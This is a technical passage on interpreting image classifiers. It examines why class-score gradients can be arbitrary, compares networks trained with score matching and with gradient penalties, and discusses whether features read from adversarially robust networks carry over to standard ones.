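A more basic objection is that a class score's gradient may not describe the decision. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, note that a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores. Adding the same function of the image to every score therefore changes no prediction, but it can change the gradients completely.

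Suppose an image has two pixels, and the gradient is (2, 0) for the "dog" score and (0, 1) for the "cat" score. Adding the same function, with gradient (10, −10), to both scores changes their gradients to (12, −10) and (10, −9). Both saliency maps look very different from before, but the network makes the same decisions with the same confidence, and the difference between the two gradients is still (2, −1).

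Gradients of the loss avoid this problem because the added function cancels out, but they are sensitive to tiny, rapid ripples in the loss. A ripple with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* gives a common defense of robust networks that is only partly right. It argues that the gradient can't be arbitrary because adversarial training uses it to construct attacks, which makes the training loss depend on it. But PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and adding the same function to every class score leaves the loss unchanged for both clean and attacked images. A robust network's raw class scores are therefore as unconstrained as a standard network's. The argument is stronger for loss gradients, because L2 training penalizes their length and so discourages large, meaningless components.

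If gradients could be almost anything, their recognizable structure needs an explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that it arises because training teaches a classifier something about how probable different images are. They treat the score for "dog" as the logarithm of how probable the image is as a photograph of a dog, up to a constant. The gradient of that score then points toward a more typical dog photograph. An image that maximizes the score shows a typical dog according to the network, but the features that make it typical may differ from those the network uses to tell dogs from cats.

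To test this, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with an extra term that made the implied probabilities match real images better (score matching) or worse (anti-score matching). They trained another with a penalty on the gradient's length. The last column shows how often a separate classifier recognized images made by maximizing each network's class scores.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Generated images recognized (%) |
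|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.60 | 80.07 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Anti-score matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |

The network trained to match real images less closely was more accurate than the one trained to match them more closely, but its images were far less recognizable. A network that produces clearer images is therefore not necessarily more accurate. L2 adversarial training implies a similar penalty on gradient length, so the same may be true of L2-trained networks. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured such a link but did not test it.

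Srinivas and Fleuret also removed the pixels with the smallest gradients and checked how well the standard ResNet still classified the images. Oddly, it did better when the pixels were selected using gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks than when they were selected using its own. Srinivas and Fleuret take this as a sign that the other networks' gradients explain the standard network better. But those gradients may simply be better at locating the object, which would help with almost any classifier.

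This also affects the evidence for the three regimes of robustness, which comes from comparing gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of what makes an image more probable. A close match shows that a gradient resembles the structure of photographs, but not that it describes how the network classifies images.

If the scores for "dog" and "cat" both describe their classes well, an ideal classifier would use the difference between them to choose. A reader who wants to know why a network preferred "dog" can therefore take the gradient of that difference, which cancels any function added to both scores. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using the gradients of single class scores. If these gradients are used anyway, they recommend using them only with gradient-penalized or score-matched networks. Their warning also applies to class visualizations made by maximizing a raw score, a method Olah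 and colleagues prefer because it gives better pictures.

### From a robust network to a standard one

People often study a robust network because its features are easier to read, even though they plan to use a standard network, which may have learned different features. In an artificial task by Tsipras and colleagues, the standard classifier relies on thousands of weak features, while the robust one relies on a single strong feature. Someone who studied the robust classifier to understand the standard one would be wrong about which features the standard one uses.

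Measurements on deep networks also point to real differences. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) examined whether pairs of CIFAR-10 networks ignore the same changes to an image. ResNets of different depths agreed well when both had standard or both had adversarial training, and much less well when their training differed. Robust networks agreed closely even between a ResNet and a VGG network. In *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022), different architectures became more similar as ε increased.

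Findings from one robust network may therefore carry over to other robust networks, especially at large budgets, but less reliably to a standard network. A small L2 budget changes training less, so it would plausibly keep a network closer to its standard counterpart. Similar clean accuracy doesn't establish that the two are close, since networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that a robust network's accuracy can stay high under attack while its internal representation shifts substantially, so its features may also change between clean and altered images.

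Someone who finds that an L2-trained ResNet-50 relies heavily on backgrounds, and assumes the same of the standard version, would probably overestimate how much the standard version relies on them.

When a robust network's images suggest a feature, it is safer to test for that feature directly in standard networks. Boreiko and colleagues did this with the watermark on "Granny Smith" images, after getting the idea from a robust network's counterfactual images. A search that starts from a robust network's images will still tend to miss faint patterns that are useful to standard networks, because adversarial training removes them. A feature's absence from a robust network is therefore weak evidence that standard networks don't use it.
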